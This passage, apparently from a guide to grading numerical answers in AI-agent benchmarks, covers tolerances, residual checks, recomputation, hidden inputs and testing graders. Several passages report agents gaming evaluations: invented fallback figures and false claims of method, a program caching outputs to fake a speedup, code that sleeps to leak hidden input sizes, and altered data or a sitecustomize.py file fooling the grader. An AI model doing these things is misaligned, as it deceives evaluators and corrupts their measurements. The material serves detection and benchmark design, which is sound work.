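| Moves it the wrong way | 999.99 | 0.00002 | 2 |

A tolerance of 0.0001 on the position accepts all three programs. The same tolerance on the displacement would reject both wrong ones by a wide margin. Sun and colleagues compare displacements in most of their particle tasks so that large coordinates can't hide an error in the update.

Subtracting the starting position also makes rounding error larger relative to the result. Storing a position near 1,000 in single precision can change it by up to 0.00003. That is 0.3% of the displacement, so a relative tolerance of 0.0001 would fail many correct programs too. The builder has to allow for this error or give the agent smaller coordinates. Several of Sun and colleagues' tasks use a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ for velocity and 10⁻³ for displacement, probably for this reason.

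A very tight tolerance on the position can serve the same purpose. The `xpbd` task, which simulates cloth, compares positions directly but allows a relative error of only 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, about four times the unit roundoff. It also compares the velocities.

The same idea applies to any part of an answer that a trivial program would get right. In one fluid task, Sun and colleagues subtract the position each particle would reach if it kept its initial velocity, and compare only the remainder. A builder who asks for a forecast of tomorrow's temperature could likewise compare the predicted change from today instead of the temperature itself.

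Even the change can contain one large effect and one small one. When Sun and colleagues reversed gravity in their `pic_flip` reference, the error was only 1.7 times the tolerance, because gravity changes the fluid much less in one step than the pressure correction does. A separate question about the small effect would detect such a mistake more reliably.

### Residual checks

A grader that checks the residual does not need a stored answer. Any method that solves the equation passes, and the reference solver's error can't affect the verdict.

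For their manufactured pressure problem, a Poisson equation Ax = b with about 15 million unknowns, Sun and colleagues apply three conditions:

1. The relative residual ‖b − Ax‖₂ / ‖b‖₂ is below 10⁻⁶.
2. The absolute value of the mean of x is below 10⁻⁴ of its root mean square.
3. Cells inside the solid obstacle contain exactly zero.

The second condition is necessary because the equation has infinitely many solutions. A version with three cells in a row shows why:

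x₁ − x₂ = 1
−x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ = 0
−x₂ + x₃ = −1

Both (1, 0, −1) and (6, 5, 4) solve the equation exactly, since it contains only differences between cell values. The prompt specifies the solution with mean zero, and the grader has to test for that separately. The cells inside the obstacle do not appear in the equation, so the values the program writes there do not affect the residual.

The grader also has to compute the residual from the returned x. Many iterative solvers update an estimate of the residual at each step instead of recomputing it, and in single precision this estimate can drift away from the true value. A program could therefore report convergence because its estimate is within the limit, even though the true residual of the returned solution is not.

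Residuals close to the limit are normal in this kind of check, because a solver stops as soon as it meets the requirement. Among the correct submissions that Sun and colleagues graded by residual, the median submission had a residual 0.73 times its tolerance. Small differences between the agent's calculation of the residual and the grader's can therefore change the verdict. Two of their tasks use Newton's method, which solves a nonlinear equation through a series of linear ones, and ask for a relative residual of 10⁻³. The grader recomputes the residual in double precision and accepts up to 1.05 × 10⁻³ in one task and 1.01 × 10⁻³ in the other.

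### The LINPACK and LAPACK tests

A fixed limit such as 10⁻⁶ suits an iterative solver that stops at a prescribed accuracy. For a direct solver, which works through a fixed series of operations, the builder can ask whether the residual is as small as rounding allows. High-Performance Linpack, the program behind the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, fills a matrix with random numbers, solves Ax = b and requires

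‖Ax − b‖∞ / (u · n · (‖A‖∞ ‖x‖∞ + ‖b‖∞)) < 16.

Here u is the unit roundoff, n is the number of unknowns, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector or the largest sum of absolute values in a row of a matrix. The terms in the denominator make the test independent of the units of A and b and let the permitted residual grow with the size of the problem. For 10,000 unknowns in double precision, the residual may be at most 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ of ‖A‖∞‖x‖∞ + ‖b‖∞, so machines that add the numbers in different orders can still pass.

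LAPACK, a standard library of linear-algebra routines, comes with test programs built on similar ratios. For a solution of Ax = b, the ratio is

‖b − Ax‖ / (‖A‖ ‖x‖ u),

and the usual threshold is 30. Other ratios check that the factors of a matrix multiply back to the original, or that vectors that should be perpendicular are. These properties hold whichever sign a program gives its vectors, so the tests don't need to treat the arbitrary choice of sign as a special case.

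*HPCAgent-Bench* borrows the threshold of 30 for a different purpose, to distinguish ordinary variation in the order of additions from unstable output, caused for example by threads overwriting each other's results. It runs the same compiled program twice and divides the largest difference between the outputs by ε·√ℓ times the largest value in the first output. This divisor is the same kind of rounding allowance that sets the benchmark's minimum atol. The runs agree if the result is no more than 30. Each run must also pass the comparison with the reference.

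### A small residual with a large error

The residual measures how well x satisfies the equation, which can be very different from its distance to the true solution. The two are related by

‖x − x*‖ / ‖x*‖ ≤ κ · ‖b − Ax‖ / ‖b‖,

where x* is the exact solution and κ = ‖A‖‖A⁻¹‖ is the condition number of the matrix. The earlier pair of equations, x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001, has a condition number of about 40,000. The wrong solution x = 0, y = 2 has a relative residual of 0.000035, so the bound allows a relative error of 1.4. The actual error is 1, or 100%. To guarantee an error below 1%, the grader would have to require a residual below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

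A small residual can also leave a large error in large simulations. For an empty box on the Poisson task's grid of 256 × 256 × 256 cells, the condition number is about 80,000, excluding the constant solution that the mean condition removes. A relative residual of 10⁻⁶ therefore guarantees only that the pressure field is within about 8% of the exact one. Most solvers probably come much closer, because the error gets that large only when it lies almost entirely in the smoothest patterns across the box.

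A residual check is therefore a good test of the request "solve this equation to this accuracy", but a weak one for a question about the pressure in one cell. LAPACK's tests multiply the error against a known solution by an estimate of 1/κ before comparing it with the threshold, which allows a larger error when the problem is badly conditioned. A builder who needs an accurate solution can use a better-conditioned problem, tighten the residual limit in proportion to κ, or compare x with a reference value. In single precision, rounding may make a much tighter residual limit impossible to meet.

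### Statistical comparison

For a chaotic simulation, the grader has to compare distributions instead of individual values. Climate modellers met this problem whenever they moved a model to a new computer. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, replaced a subjective comparison by experts with an automatic test:

1. Run the trusted model 151 times for one simulated year, each time with random changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ in the initial air temperature. The runs drift apart and map out the model's natural variation.
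2. Reduce each run to yearly global averages of about 120 variables, such as cloud cover and wind speed, and put them all on a common scale.
3. Convert these averages, many of which rise and fall together, into uncorrelated combinations by principal component analysis, and keep the first 50.
4. Run the new version three times. A component fails if it lies more than two standard deviations from the mean of the trusted runs in at least two of the three.
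5. Reject the new version if three or more components fail.

Requiring repeated failures keeps false failures rare. If the 50 components are independent and normally distributed, each has a 4.6% chance of falling outside two standard deviations in a correct run. A test that rejected any run with such a component would fail 90% of correct runs. Under the actual rule, any given component has a 0.6% chance of failing, and the chance that three or more fail is about 0.35%. Baker and colleagues give a false-failure rate of about 0.5%.

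That rate holds only if the trusted runs cover all the variation that the grader should accept. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2016) made small code changes that should not have affected the simulated climate and examined whether the collection of runs was varied enough to accept them. They recommended a broader collection that also includes runs from different compilers. A tolerance set from runs on one machine can also miss variation that the grader should accept.

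*Nine time steps* (Milroy and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduced the computation the test needs. It replaced averages over a year with the state of the atmosphere after nine steps of the model, or four and a half simulated hours. By then the small temperature changes had spread enough to give a usable distribution. Global averages can hide regional errors that cancel, so a version of the test for the ocean compares individual grid points.

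For a single average, a simpler test is enough. Suppose correct answers are normally distributed around the reference value with a standard deviation σ, and the grader accepts anything within 1.96σ. It fails 5% of correct answers, and the chance of detecting a mistake depends on how far the mistake shifts the average:

| Shift caused by the mistake | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 17% |
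| 2σ | 52% |
| 3σ | 85% |
| 4σ | 98% |

For the average of 10,000 steps of the logistic map, σ is 0.0035, so the grader would reliably detect shifts above roughly 0.014. Four times as many steps would halve that threshold.

The prompt should fix the number of steps or samples, and the builder should determine σ independently. If the grader takes σ from the agent's output, an agent that draws very few samples gets a wide tolerance and is more likely to pass with a wrong program. Because a wide tolerance can hide an error, a passing result means only that the test found no difference large enough to detect.

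### Matching the rule to the answer

| Kind of answer | Comparison | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Label, choice or count | Exact match after parsing | Formatting; items close to a threshold |
| One number well away from zero | Relative tolerance | Wrong argument taken as the reference |
| Number that may be close to zero | Absolute tolerance in the units of the answer | Library default of the wrong size |
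| Positive number that may span many orders of magnitude | Difference between logarithms | Answers of exactly zero |
| Set or ranked list | Jaccard similarity or precision at K | Near ties at the cut-off |
| Shares of a whole | Absolute difference for each share | Rare groups smaller than the tolerance |
| Array in which every entry matters | Elementwise test and relative L2 error | A large atol that hides small entries |
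| Array with a few borderline entries | Relative L2 error, or a limit on the number of mismatches | One serious error among many correct entries |
| New state after a simulation step | Relative L2 error of the change | Rounding exposed by the subtraction |
| Solution of an equation | Residual, plus conditions that select one solution | Bad conditioning |
| Chaotic or random output | Statistics from a fixed number of runs or samples | Too few samples to detect a mistake |

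## Recomputing the answer at grading time

Builders usually compute a reference value before any agent starts work. This fails when the right answer depends on something they don't control. An agent that times a program gets a number specific to its machine. An agent that draws its own sample or downloads this week's data works from numbers the builder has never seen, and one that installs its own packages may get versions released after the builder stored the answer.

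Even where a stored value is possible, recomputing can allow a tighter tolerance. In the earlier example of a model whose accuracy varied more between machines than between runs on one machine, a stored value needed a tolerance of about 0.010. If the grader makes its three runs on the agent's machine, a tolerance of about 0.0025 is enough for the same average false-failure rate.

### Which program to run, and where

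The simplest method is to rerun the agent's code where the agent left it. This shows whether the code produces the reported number, but not whether the code is right. It takes as much computing time as the original run and requires no reference program. If the program saved its result the first time and reads that file on later runs, the rerun repeats the number without computing anything, so the grader should delete earlier outputs first. The grader should also check the running time, because an hour-long job that finishes in two seconds may have read a saved result.

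The grader can instead run a trusted program, one that the builder wrote and checked, in the agent's environment. This shows what a correct program gives with that processor, those libraries and those data. The builder has to make the program work under whatever versions the agent might install, which takes more effort than storing one number. The agent's changes to the environment also affect the trusted program. Suppose the task is to report the mean of the eight measurements used earlier, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 ms, and the agent decides the 9 is an outlier and removes it from the data file. The agent's program and the trusted program then both give 4.43 ms, although the correct mean is 5 ms. A changed library can have the same effect. Python runs a file called `sitecustomize.py` at startup if it finds one, and code in that file can replace a NumPy function in every later program, including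 the grader's.

A clean copy avoids both problems. The grader starts a new container from the original image, copies in only the files the prompt requires, and runs both programs there. With the original data file, both give 5 ms, which doesn't match the reported 4.43. The builder needs a second container and, if the hardware affects the answer, a machine of the same model. Honest work can also fail in a clean copy that lacks a package the agent had good reason to install, so the prompt should require a list of packages. The copy should have no network access and contain no reference values, so that the agent's program can't look up the answer while it runs.

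The reference program and the agent's program should run in separate processes. Gao and colleagues mention that some kernels in KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU code, did nothing and still passed because their output occupied memory that already held the reference result. Their own benchmark starts a fresh process for each operator it tests.

### Comparing the report, the program and the trusted result

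A full check has five steps:

1. Record the processor, GPU, driver, thread count and package versions, and take checksums of the input files. The grader should collect these from outside the container, since the agent could have altered the tools inside. For a Docker container, `docker diff` lists every file that the agent added, changed or deleted, except on attached volumes.
2. Delete earlier outputs and run the agent's program several times, starting a new process each time.
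3. Compare the agent's report with the outputs of its own program.
4. Run the trusted program several times in the same environment and compare its outputs with those of the agent's program.
5. Repeat both runs in a clean copy if the first step turned up changes that could affect the answer.

Suppose the agent has to train a classifier and report its accuracy, and five reruns of its program give 0.8841, 0.8836, 0.8849, 0.8838 and 0.8846. The mean is 0.8842 and the standard deviation is 0.00054. For five runs, a 95% prediction interval extends 3.04 standard deviations, or 0.0017, on either side of the mean. The grader would therefore accept a reported accuracy of 0.884 but not 0.912. If all the reruns agree exactly, the tolerance still needs the minimum for rounding described earlier.

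The combination of results narrows down what went wrong:

| Agent's report | Agent's program | Trusted program | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.885 | Correct work |
| 0.912 | 0.884 | 0.885 | Invented, recalled or miscopied figure |
| 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.885 | Honest report of a faulty program |
| 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.885 | Faulty program, and a figure from elsewhere |
| 0.885 | Crashes | 0.885 | Figure from elsewhere, or a missing file |
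| 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.861, but 0.885 in a clean copy | Altered data or library |

A grader that compared only the report with the trusted result would pass the fourth and fifth rows. A mismatch between an agent's report and its program doesn't prove dishonesty, though, because the agent may have edited the program after the run it reported. The prompt should tell the agent to run the final version of its program and report that result.

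Agents sometimes invent figures. Ye and colleagues had experts read the agents' work in early evaluations, and the experts found that some agents had submitted "best-guess fallback" answers and others had falsely claimed to have obtained results by a procedure such as visual inspection. After improving the prompt and the masking of the papers, they found no sign of guessing in the final runs.

The program itself can also contain a fallback. If it prints a stored 0.885 whenever its training step fails, and the agent remembered that value from a paper, all three numbers agree. Ye and colleagues found that a language model reading the agent's transcript easily caught most cheating of this sort. Changing the input data is another test, because a stored constant stays the same when the data change.

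Recomputing can take a lot of computer time. Ye and colleagues chose papers whose main results take less than six hours to compute on a four-core workstation with one GPU. Running the agent's program and a trusted one five times each could take up to 60 hours for a single paper. A builder who can't spare that much time can recompute a random fifth of the answers. An agent that invents ten figures then has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of going undetected, although most of the invented figures still go unchecked.

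### Fresh hidden inputs

When the agent hands in a program, the grader can run it on inputs the agent has never seen. *HPCAgent-Bench* generates these from two secret seeds, one for a scoring tool that agents can call while they work and one for the final grade. Each draw picks new array sizes within a declared range and fills the arrays with uniform, normal or lognormal random numbers. The grader compares the program's output with that of a reference program on the same input.

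The benchmark's builders also tried weakening this protection by keeping the inputs fixed. One agent's program for summing an array then appeared to run 5,309 times faster than the baseline, because it had saved its earlier result and returned it whenever the memory address and a few sampled entries matched. On new inputs, it was 20 times faster. Its answers on the fixed input were all correct, so no tolerance could have rejected them.

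Fresh inputs also have to cover the cases the task allows. One task asks for the first array entry above a threshold. The input generator that agents could read always put the only such entry between 40% and 70% of the way through the array. Twelve final programs searched that range first, which gives the wrong answer if an earlier entry also qualifies. The grader rejected them because the benchmark has a second generator, hidden from agents, that puts an earlier match in every input. The benchmark's builders also found 18 tasks adopted from other benchmarks in which an answer that ignored its input had passed.

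Hidden inputs can leak through the grader's feedback. The scoring tool in *HPCAgent-Bench* returns only a speedup, but one agent tried to infer the hidden input sizes from it by submitting code that slept for a time calculated from those sizes. The agent gained nothing because the final grade used a different seed. The benchmark now flags implausible speeds and code that sleeps, reads timers, uses files or loads other code while it runs. People inspect the flagged programs, which were 54 of 10,633 graded submissions.

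Gao and colleagues keep 80 hidden cases for each operator in addition to 20 public ones. They also offer an optional second trial, though the default leaderboard runs only one. After a program passes a case, the grader draws a new input from the same generator, changes every floating-point array in it by 0.01 in case the seed repeats, and runs both the program and the reference on it. The case counts only if the program passes both times. This catches a program that saves its first output and returns it again, but it roughly doubles the computation for cases that pass the first trial.

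### How much two agreeing runs show

Repeating a run on the same input tests whether the program's output is stable. The repeat-run check of *HPCAgent-Bench*, described earlier, uses a public input and lets the two outputs differ by at most 30 times the rounding allowance. For single-precision sums of 10,000 terms, this bound is 0.00036 times the largest value. Two outputs that each pass the comparison with the reference could differ by as much as 0.0020 times that value, so the repeat-run check is nearly six times stricter. It can therefore detect threads that overwrite each other's results even when each output passes the reference comparison. The bound grows with the number of terms, and above roughly 360,000 terms in single precision, any two outputs that pass the reference comparison also pass the repeat-run check, so repeating the run adds nothing.

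Two runs still miss most occasional faults. If threads collide in one run out of ten, both runs are clean 81% of the time.

### Regrading on a second machine

A program that gives the same answer every time on one machine may still fail on another. *HPCAgent-Bench* graded the final answers from one group of tasks on an AMD MI300A, then regraded them on an NVIDIA GH200. The two have different GPUs and different processors, x86 in the MI300A and 72-core Arm in the GH200. Among answers without device-specific code, 583 of 592 CPU answers and 493 of 512 GPU answers stayed correct.

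Changing the machine therefore caused false failures in at most 1.5% of the CPU answers and 3.7% of the GPU answers. The true rates may be lower, since some of the 28 programs could contain real faults that appear only with another thread count or GPU. A builder who repeats this experiment should read every answer whose verdict changes, because each one reveals a problem in the grader or the program.

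Many answers could not run on the second machine. Of the C answers, 29% used features specific to x86 processors, and of the answers in HIP, AMD's language for GPU programs, 25% used features that only AMD supports. The grader skipped these answers instead of marking them wrong. That is fair when portability is not part of the task, but it means the high percentages describe only the portable answers.

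### Answers reported with an uncertainty

Some answers are measurements with errors of their own, such as a running time averaged over repeats or an integral estimated from random samples. An agent can report such an answer as x ± U_x, and the grader can make its own measurement, with uncertainty U_ref. Calibration laboratories face the same problem when they measure the same object and compare results, which they call proficiency testing. They use the score

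E = |x − ref| / √(U_x² + U_ref²)

and accept the result if E ≤ 1. ISO (2022) includes this score in ISO 13528, the international standard on the statistics of such comparisons.

If the agent reports 12.30 ± 0.04 and the reference is 12.26 ± 0.03, the values differ by 0.04. The combined uncertainty is √(0.0016 + 0.0009) = 0.05, so E is 0.8 and the answer passes. An answer of 12.32 ± 0.04 would score 1.2 and fail.

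Both uncertainties must be defined the same way. The score uses expanded uncertainties, usually two standard deviations. An agent that takes "±" to mean one standard deviation would report the first measurement as 12.30 ± 0.02, and the same work would fail with an E of 1.1. The prompt should therefore specify which uncertainty to report.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and both uncertainties are two correctly estimated standard deviations, the score fails 4.6% of correct answers. An edition of the standard from GSO, the standards organisation of the Gulf states, warns that E has no such probability unless both uncertainties use the same multiple of the standard deviation and rest on equivalent amounts of data. (It also treats a score of exactly 1 as a warning sign, which rarely matters in practice.)

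The agent's result is not independent of the reference when both come from the same data. In the earlier example of the black-hole mass peak at 9.9 solar masses, an agent that reports an interval as wide as the paper's would pass with any peak between about 9.1 and 10.7 solar masses. A fixed tolerance suits such a task better.

### Why the stated uncertainty needs a cap

An agent can pass with almost any value if it states a large enough uncertainty. An answer of 12.90 ± 1 is far from 12.26, but its E is only 0.64. GSO notes that a score within the limits indicates success only if the uncertainties are valid and the deviation is small enough for whoever needs the result.

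The standard suggests a practical upper limit on the standard uncertainty of 1.5 times the standard deviation of the participants' results, estimated so that outliers have little effect. A builder can use the results of several correct programs in place of the participants' results. If those results have a standard deviation of 0.02, the limit is 0.03, or 0.06 as an expanded uncertainty. In proficiency testing, such a limit only flags a result for review, because a larger uncertainty can still be valid. An automatic grader needs a firm rule, and the prompt should state it. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, gives an example of a "constrained" rule, which requires the uncertainty to stay below a limit.

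One way to apply the cap is to replace any larger uncertainty with 0.06 before calculating E. The answer 12.90 ± 1 then scores 9.5 and fails, while 12.30 ± 0.10, whose stated uncertainty is only somewhat too large, scores 0.6 and passes.

With this cap, the largest difference that can pass is √(0.06² + 0.03²) = 0.067. An agent can always claim the full 0.06, so the builder should choose this cap only if an error of 0.067 would be acceptable. The grader can also rerun the agent's program several times to check whether the spread of its results matches the uncertainty the agent claimed.

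An agent that understates its uncertainty can fail with a value that would otherwise pass. An answer of 12.30 ± 0.001 scores 1.3 and fails, although 12.30 ± 0.04 passed. Failing the answer is right if the task tests whether the agent can judge its own error. If only the value matters, the prompt should not ask for an uncertainty.

### Acceptance limits and two wrong decisions

Some tasks set a requirement instead of asking for a particular value, such as training a model to at least 0.90 accuracy. The grader measures that accuracy on a finite test set, so its measurement has an error too. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reprints JCGM 106, an international guide to deciding whether a measured product meets its specification. The guide separates tolerance limits, which apply to the true value, from acceptance limits, which apply to the measured value. The gap between them is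 a guard band.

The guide calls the probability of accepting an item that doesn't meet the requirement the consumer's risk, and the probability of rejecting one that does the producer's risk. For a grader, these are the false-pass and false-failure rates. With 3,600 test examples, an accuracy near 0.90 has a standard deviation of about 0.005, and the choice of acceptance limit changes both rates:

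| True accuracy | Passes if the limit is 0.90 | Passes if the limit is 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.895, should fail | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.905, should pass | 84% | 16% |

The guard band of 0.01 nearly eliminates false passes for the weaker model but fails the better one 84% of the time. OIML treats the choice of limits as a policy decision that depends on the consequences of each error. A builder certifying that a model is safe to deploy might want the guard band, while one comparing agents probably wants similar rates for both errors.

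The guide also distinguishes the probability that an unsuitable item passes from the probability that an accepted item is unsuitable. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are wrong, and the grader passes 10% of the wrong answers and all 10 right ones. It then accepts 19 answers, of which 9 are wrong. On a hard benchmark, a modest false-pass rate can mean that nearly half of the reported successes are wrong.

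The grader can also measure again, which the guide lists as a third option alongside accepting and rejecting. In the example, it could pass accuracies of 0.91 or more, fail those below 0.89 and test the rest on more examples. Four times as many examples would halve the standard deviation and allow limits of 0.895 and 0.905. The grader might never reach a decision on a model whose true accuracy is very close to 0.90, so the builder needs to limit the number of repeats.

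### When to give no verdict

A grader should return "no verdict" when its evidence can't separate a correct answer from a wrong one and the agent is not to blame. This covers:

- a measurement that is still between the limits after the permitted repeats;
- a trusted program that crashes in an environment the prompt allowed, or whose results vary by more than the tolerance;
- hardware that the answer depends on and the grader no longer has;
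- a case that is ungradeable because rounding alone could exceed the tolerance.

The grader should fail an agent if the agent's program crashes or exceeds the stated time limit, or if a file required by the prompt is missing. Otherwise an agent could improve its score by making hard tasks impossible to grade, for example by writing a program that gives a different answer on every run. If the prompt requires a repeatable result, the grader should fail such a program. Before failing the agent, the grader should confirm that the trusted program runs normally in a clean copy.

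Tasks without a verdict can change a score by several points. If an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, fails 20, and gets no verdict on 10, its pass rate on the graded tasks is 78%. Counting the 10 as failures gives 70%, and counting them as passes gives 80%. Reporting this range with the number of passes, failures and tasks without a verdict is better than reporting 78% alone. If another agent scores 75% with every task graded, the data don't show which agent is better.

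Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, because of infrastructure issues. The missing 23 problems are 4.6% of the benchmark. If a model solved 334 of the 477, it would score 70.0% on the problems it attempted, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

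When Epoch AI compared companies that host models, it retried each failed request up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, because reliability was part of what it wanted to measure. For the scores on its public benchmarking page, it normally resolves all errors before reporting results. A builder who grades agents can usually do the same by rerunning the undecided cases first. If some remain undecided, the builder should compare all the agents on the same tasks, since tasks that are hard to grade may also be hard to solve.

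## Testing whether the grader fails correct answers or passes wrong ones

The reference value, the tolerance and the comparison rule all rest on estimates, so the finished grader needs testing too. The builder tests it on answers already known to be right or wrong. Some come from correct variants, which are versions of a correct program changed in ways that keep it correct. The share of these that the grader fails estimates its false-failure rate. Others come from planted errors, which are small deliberate mistakes in a correct program, and the share that pass estimates the false-pass rate.

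### Running the test

1. **Make correct variants** by changing anything the prompt leaves open, such as the order of additions, the thread count, the compiler flags, the library versions, the machine or the algorithm.
2. **Plant errors**, one small mistake per copy of the program. Good candidates are mistakes an agent could plausibly make, such as a missing term, a wrong sign, an index that is off by one or a solver that stops too early.
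3. **Run every version through the real grader**, including the code that reads the answer file, and record the error divided by the tolerance. For an elementwise test, this ratio is the largest value of |x − ref| / (atol + rtol·|ref|) in the array. An answer passes if its ratio is at most 1.
4. **Plot the ratios** on a logarithmic scale, with one colour for the variants and another for the planted errors.
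5. **Inspect the cases nearest 1**, on both sides, until each has an explanation.

Take the sample standard deviation of the eight measurements used earlier, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 ms. The reference value is √(32/7), or 2.13809 ms. With a tolerance of 0.01 ms, the test might look like this:

| Program | Answer (ms) | Error / tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in single precision | 2.13809 | below 0.0001 |
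| Correct, rounded to two decimal places | 2.14 | 0.19 |
| Measures deviations from the median | 2.204 | 6.6 |
| Divides by n instead of n − 1 | 2.000 | 14 |
| Skips the first measurement | 1.902 | 24 |
| Skips the last measurement | 1.512 | 63 |
| Adds 1 ms to every measurement | 2.13809 | 0 |

The correct answers have ratios below 0.2, and every mistake that changes the answer has a ratio above 6, so the tolerance could be somewhat tighter or looser without changing which answers pass. Making it ten times as wide, at 0.1 ms, would divide every ratio by ten, and the program that uses the median would wrongly pass with a ratio of 0.66.

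The program in the last row is wrong but still gets the right spread, because adding a constant to every measurement doesn't change it. No tolerance can catch that mistake, so the builder should leave this program out when counting false passes. If the task should test that step, the builder has to ask for the mean as well.

A small test with no bad verdicts is weak evidence that the grader is accurate. If n independent correct variants all pass, the true false-failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n. With 20 variants this limit is 14%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. The same formula gives the limit on the false-pass rate when n planted errors all fail. Both limits hold only if the test programs resemble the ones agents will write.

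### Physics simulations with a wide gap

Sun and colleagues published such a test for their 50 GPU tasks. They made the correct variants by rebuilding every reference program with fused multiply-adds switched off, which changes the rounding of nearly every expression. On the 45 tasks that compare the output with a reference, all the rebuilt programs passed, with a median ratio of 0.012 and a maximum of 0.18. On the five tasks that check a residual, the ratios were higher, from 0.30 to 0.62, as is usual for such checks.

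A rebuilt program keeps the algorithm and the loops of the original, so this experiment covers only part of the variation between honest programs. The agents' own submissions cover more. Six agents attempted all 50 tasks, and 261 of their programs produced output that the grader could compare with a reference:

| Error / tolerance | Submissions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | about 178 | Pass |
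| 0.1 to 0.6 | about 56 | Pass |
| Between 0.6 and 2.2 | 0 | |
| 2.2 and 7.6 | 2 | Fail |
| Above 100 | 25 | Fail |

Any tolerance between 0.6 and 2.2 times the chosen one would have given the same verdicts.

The two failures closest to the limit could have been false failures, so Sun and colleagues read the code. Both programs had bugs. The program with a ratio of 7.6 simulates a fluid and has to record how far each grid cell is from the nearest particle. A particle can affect cells up to about 1.87 cell widths away, but the program updated only the cells within one width. Widening three loops to two cells, with no other change, brought the ratio down to 0.16. The program with a ratio of 2.2 looks for collisions within a piece of cloth. It could search the same group of particles twice, so it recorded a few contacts twice.

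For the planted errors, Sun and colleagues chose nine tasks and made four faulty versions of each reference program. Each version had one small edit, such as a missing term, a flipped sign, a mishandled boundary, steps in the wrong order or a wrong coefficient. All 36 failed. Their median ratio was about 1,600, and 26 of them exceeded the tolerance more than a hundredfold. Four came within a factor of ten:

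| Task | Planted error | Error / tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| `mc_r` | Pressure solver stops at a residual of 10⁻² instead of 10⁻⁴ | 1.07 on public inputs, 3.4 on hidden ones |
| `pic_flip` | Gravity points the wrong way | 1.7 |
| `ccd_ee` | Search for the moment of collision stops after 15 halvings instead of 30 | 6.0 |
| `xpbd` | New positions overwrite old ones that the calculation still needs | 8.7 |

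On the public inputs alone, the `mc_r` error would have failed by only 7%. An answer must also pass on the hidden inputs, where the failure was much clearer.

The published ratios show what would happen if the builders changed all the tolerances for comparisons with a reference by the same factor:

| Tolerances multiplied by | Verdicts that would become wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 56 correct submissions fail |
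| 0.5 | At least 7 correct submissions fail |
| 2 | The version with reversed gravity passes |
| 10 | The four planted errors above and both real bugs pass |

Six of the seven correct submissions in the second row belong to `mc_r`, where the reference's own error took up half the tolerance. The builders could therefore tighten most of the tolerances considerably once they had computed that reference more accurately.

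This is good evidence, but it has gaps. The 234 passing submissions count as correct because the grader passed them, and Sun and colleagues inspected only those with the largest ratios. A wrong program with a ratio of 0.2 would look like a correct one in the plot. The planted errors test whether the grader passes wrong programs, but 41 of the 50 tasks had none.

The empty range also depends on which programs have been graded. When Sun and colleagues ran two of the agents again, a cloth-collision program by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.88 on the public inputs and 1.38 on the hidden ones. It would have passed with a tolerance 40% wider. A builder who finds a wide empty range before release should keep plotting new answers.

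### Corrupting the output instead of the program

A builder can also leave the program alone and alter its output. This takes much less computation, because one correct run can supply any number of wrong answers, so it suits pipelines that take hours to run. *HPCAgent-Bench* used this method in its study of 17 corruptions. The limits on the false-pass rate given at the start were 2.1% for short loops and 7.0% for scientific programs.

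The scientific false-pass rate halved, to at most 3.2%, when the grader also limited the relative L2 error of the whole output. Correct builds used at most 3.8% of the error this check allows, so it added little risk of failing them. This margin doesn't justify making the limit 26 times tighter, because an agent may restructure a program far more than a compiler does, and its correct answer may use more of the allowed error.

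The false-pass rate depends heavily on the corruptions, because smaller errors are more likely to pass. The 7.0% therefore can't serve as a standard for another benchmark. It is also a rate per output, while the benchmark grades each submission on several inputs and requires every output to be correct, which gives a wrong program more chances to fail. It is unclear how much this reduces false passes, because a mistake that goes undetected on one input often goes undetected on others.

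Testing a grader with corrupted outputs can't reveal a poor choice of inputs. The programs described earlier that searched the middle of an array first gave correct outputs on the original inputs. With the hidden generator, the grader rejected 35 of 84 answers to that task, 33 of them because they missed an earlier match. A builder who tested only the tolerance would have had no reason to suspect any of these answers.

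### Counting a catch only when the correct program passes

Shi counted a planted error as caught only if the check failed the faulty program and passed the correct one on the same input, because otherwise a grader that rejected everything would be credited with catching every error.

The trials of Shi's checker, numoracle, used 13 operations from the Liger-Kernel, Unsloth and vLLM libraries on two generations of GPU. They included the original kernels and correct variants that divided the work into blocks of other sizes, regrouped sums or swapped the operands of an addition or multiplication. On each GPU, numoracle checked 3,960 runs of the original kernels and 30,000 runs of the variants, and it failed none of them.

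Shi planted errors by making one edit to each copy of the source code. The seven kinds of edit included adding an extra rounding, cutting off digits in the final result instead of rounding, and shifting the end of an array by one. This gave 195 faulty kernels. Shi discarded those that always crashed or always gave exactly the same output as the correct kernel, which left 124.

| Check | Correct runs that failed | Planted errors caught, of 124 |
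|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 0 of 3,600 | 116 |
| Formula proposed for AMD's aiter library | 646 of 3,600 (18%) | 83 |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 208 of 3,600 (6%) | 76 |
| PyTorch defaults | 1,210 of 3,600 (34%) | 59 |

The runs in the middle column leave out the variants and the rows close to zero. The tolerances in the libraries' own tests cover fewer number formats. On the inputs they cover, they caught 77 planted errors and numoracle caught 106.

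PyTorch's defaults rejected about a quarter of the correct Liger and Unsloth runs and all 480 correct vLLM runs. Since they rejected every correct vLLM run, their rejections of faulty vLLM kernels were not evidence of an error, though a test that counted only rejections would have scored them highly. They therefore count as catching none of the 44 errors planted in the vLLM kernels.

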